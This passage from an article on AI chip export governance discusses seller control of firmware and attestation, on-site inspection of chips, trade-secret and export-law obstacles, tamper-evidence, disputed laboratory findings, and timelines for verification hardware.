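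The seller can also refuse to write software fixes or supply spare parts. A buyer can block a harmful update by withholding its signature, but that does not get it the fixes or parts it needs.

A later government order could require the seller to issue new firmware, stop answering the chips, or revoke the certificates behind remote attestation. Shared approval of firmware updates protects the buyer against the first kind of order but not the second. The buyer can limit the damage by insisting in advance that its chips keep running when they lose contact with the seller, though this also makes the control less useful against smugglers.

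The buyer might do better with on-site inspections than with a remote check. Scher and Thiergart write that physical inspections could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras. The June draft of the Chip Security Act lists on-site audits among its possible mechanisms. Visits by American auditors are intrusive and may be politically awkward, but the auditors could not switch off a chip after they leave.

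### Why the parties might refuse

Sellers would object first to revealing trade secrets. Baker and colleagues accept that their checks may require significant disclosures, but suggest that the loss might be smaller than expected, partly because much of the information in leading chip designs has reportedly been stolen already. This is unlikely to reassure a company that still has designs its competitors lack. Limiting disclosure to the governing component is a better answer, although inspectors would still need to see how it connects to the rest of the chip.

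US export law is also an obstacle. It covers technical information as well as goods, so showing an unpublished chip design to a foreign engineer can require a licence, in addition to any licence needed for the sale. Information freely available to the public is generally not covered, which is another reason to publish the governing component instead of showing it privately.

The seller may also fear that inspectors will learn how to defeat the control. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of a chip's private key as the main security problem for location checks, because anyone who has the key can fake the chip's location. A laboratory that takes apart hundreds of chips is well placed to learn how to extract these keys. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes an underlying conflict between preventing tampering and letting users inspect the chip, in which vendors who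 do not trust users with keys put preventing tampering first.

The seller could cancel the sampled chips' keys before the laboratory opens them. This would protect those keys, but the laboratory could still learn how to extract keys from other chips. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware governance systems should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. Under that standard, random visits would catch some tampering that the chip's own defences missed. The laboratory would also have to account for every chip it destroys, because chips falsely recorded as destroyed could be smuggled.

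A disputed finding could wreck the arrangement. Once a laboratory has ground away a chip, nobody can repeat the examination, and the seller may say that the laboratory made a mistake or planted the evidence. One suggestion in the Flashbots discussion is to do the analysis in public, somewhat like a vote recount. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate anomalies, since a mismatch may come from a software bug or a random hardware error.

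The work also needs chip designers, microscopists and firmware specialists who do not depend on the seller for business, and there are few of them. Experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely hire leading security laboratories to attack their products, so there has been little commercial demand to train more specialists. Grants for one of the main research programmes came to $4.1 million in 2024, less than half the value of the chips that inspectors would destroy in this example. AI can take over much of the code review, but laboratories would still need microscopes and people to prepare the samples.

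The schedule depends on how much has to change inside the chip. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years of serious effort, using separate devices built only for verification. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a meter inside AI chips to count calculations, and another four years for such chips to become widespread. A published governing component would probably take about as long, because it also requires a new chip. A buyer taking delivery in 2027 could arrange random sampling, short-notice visits and a basic network filter, but would have to accept the seller's existing design and signing keys.
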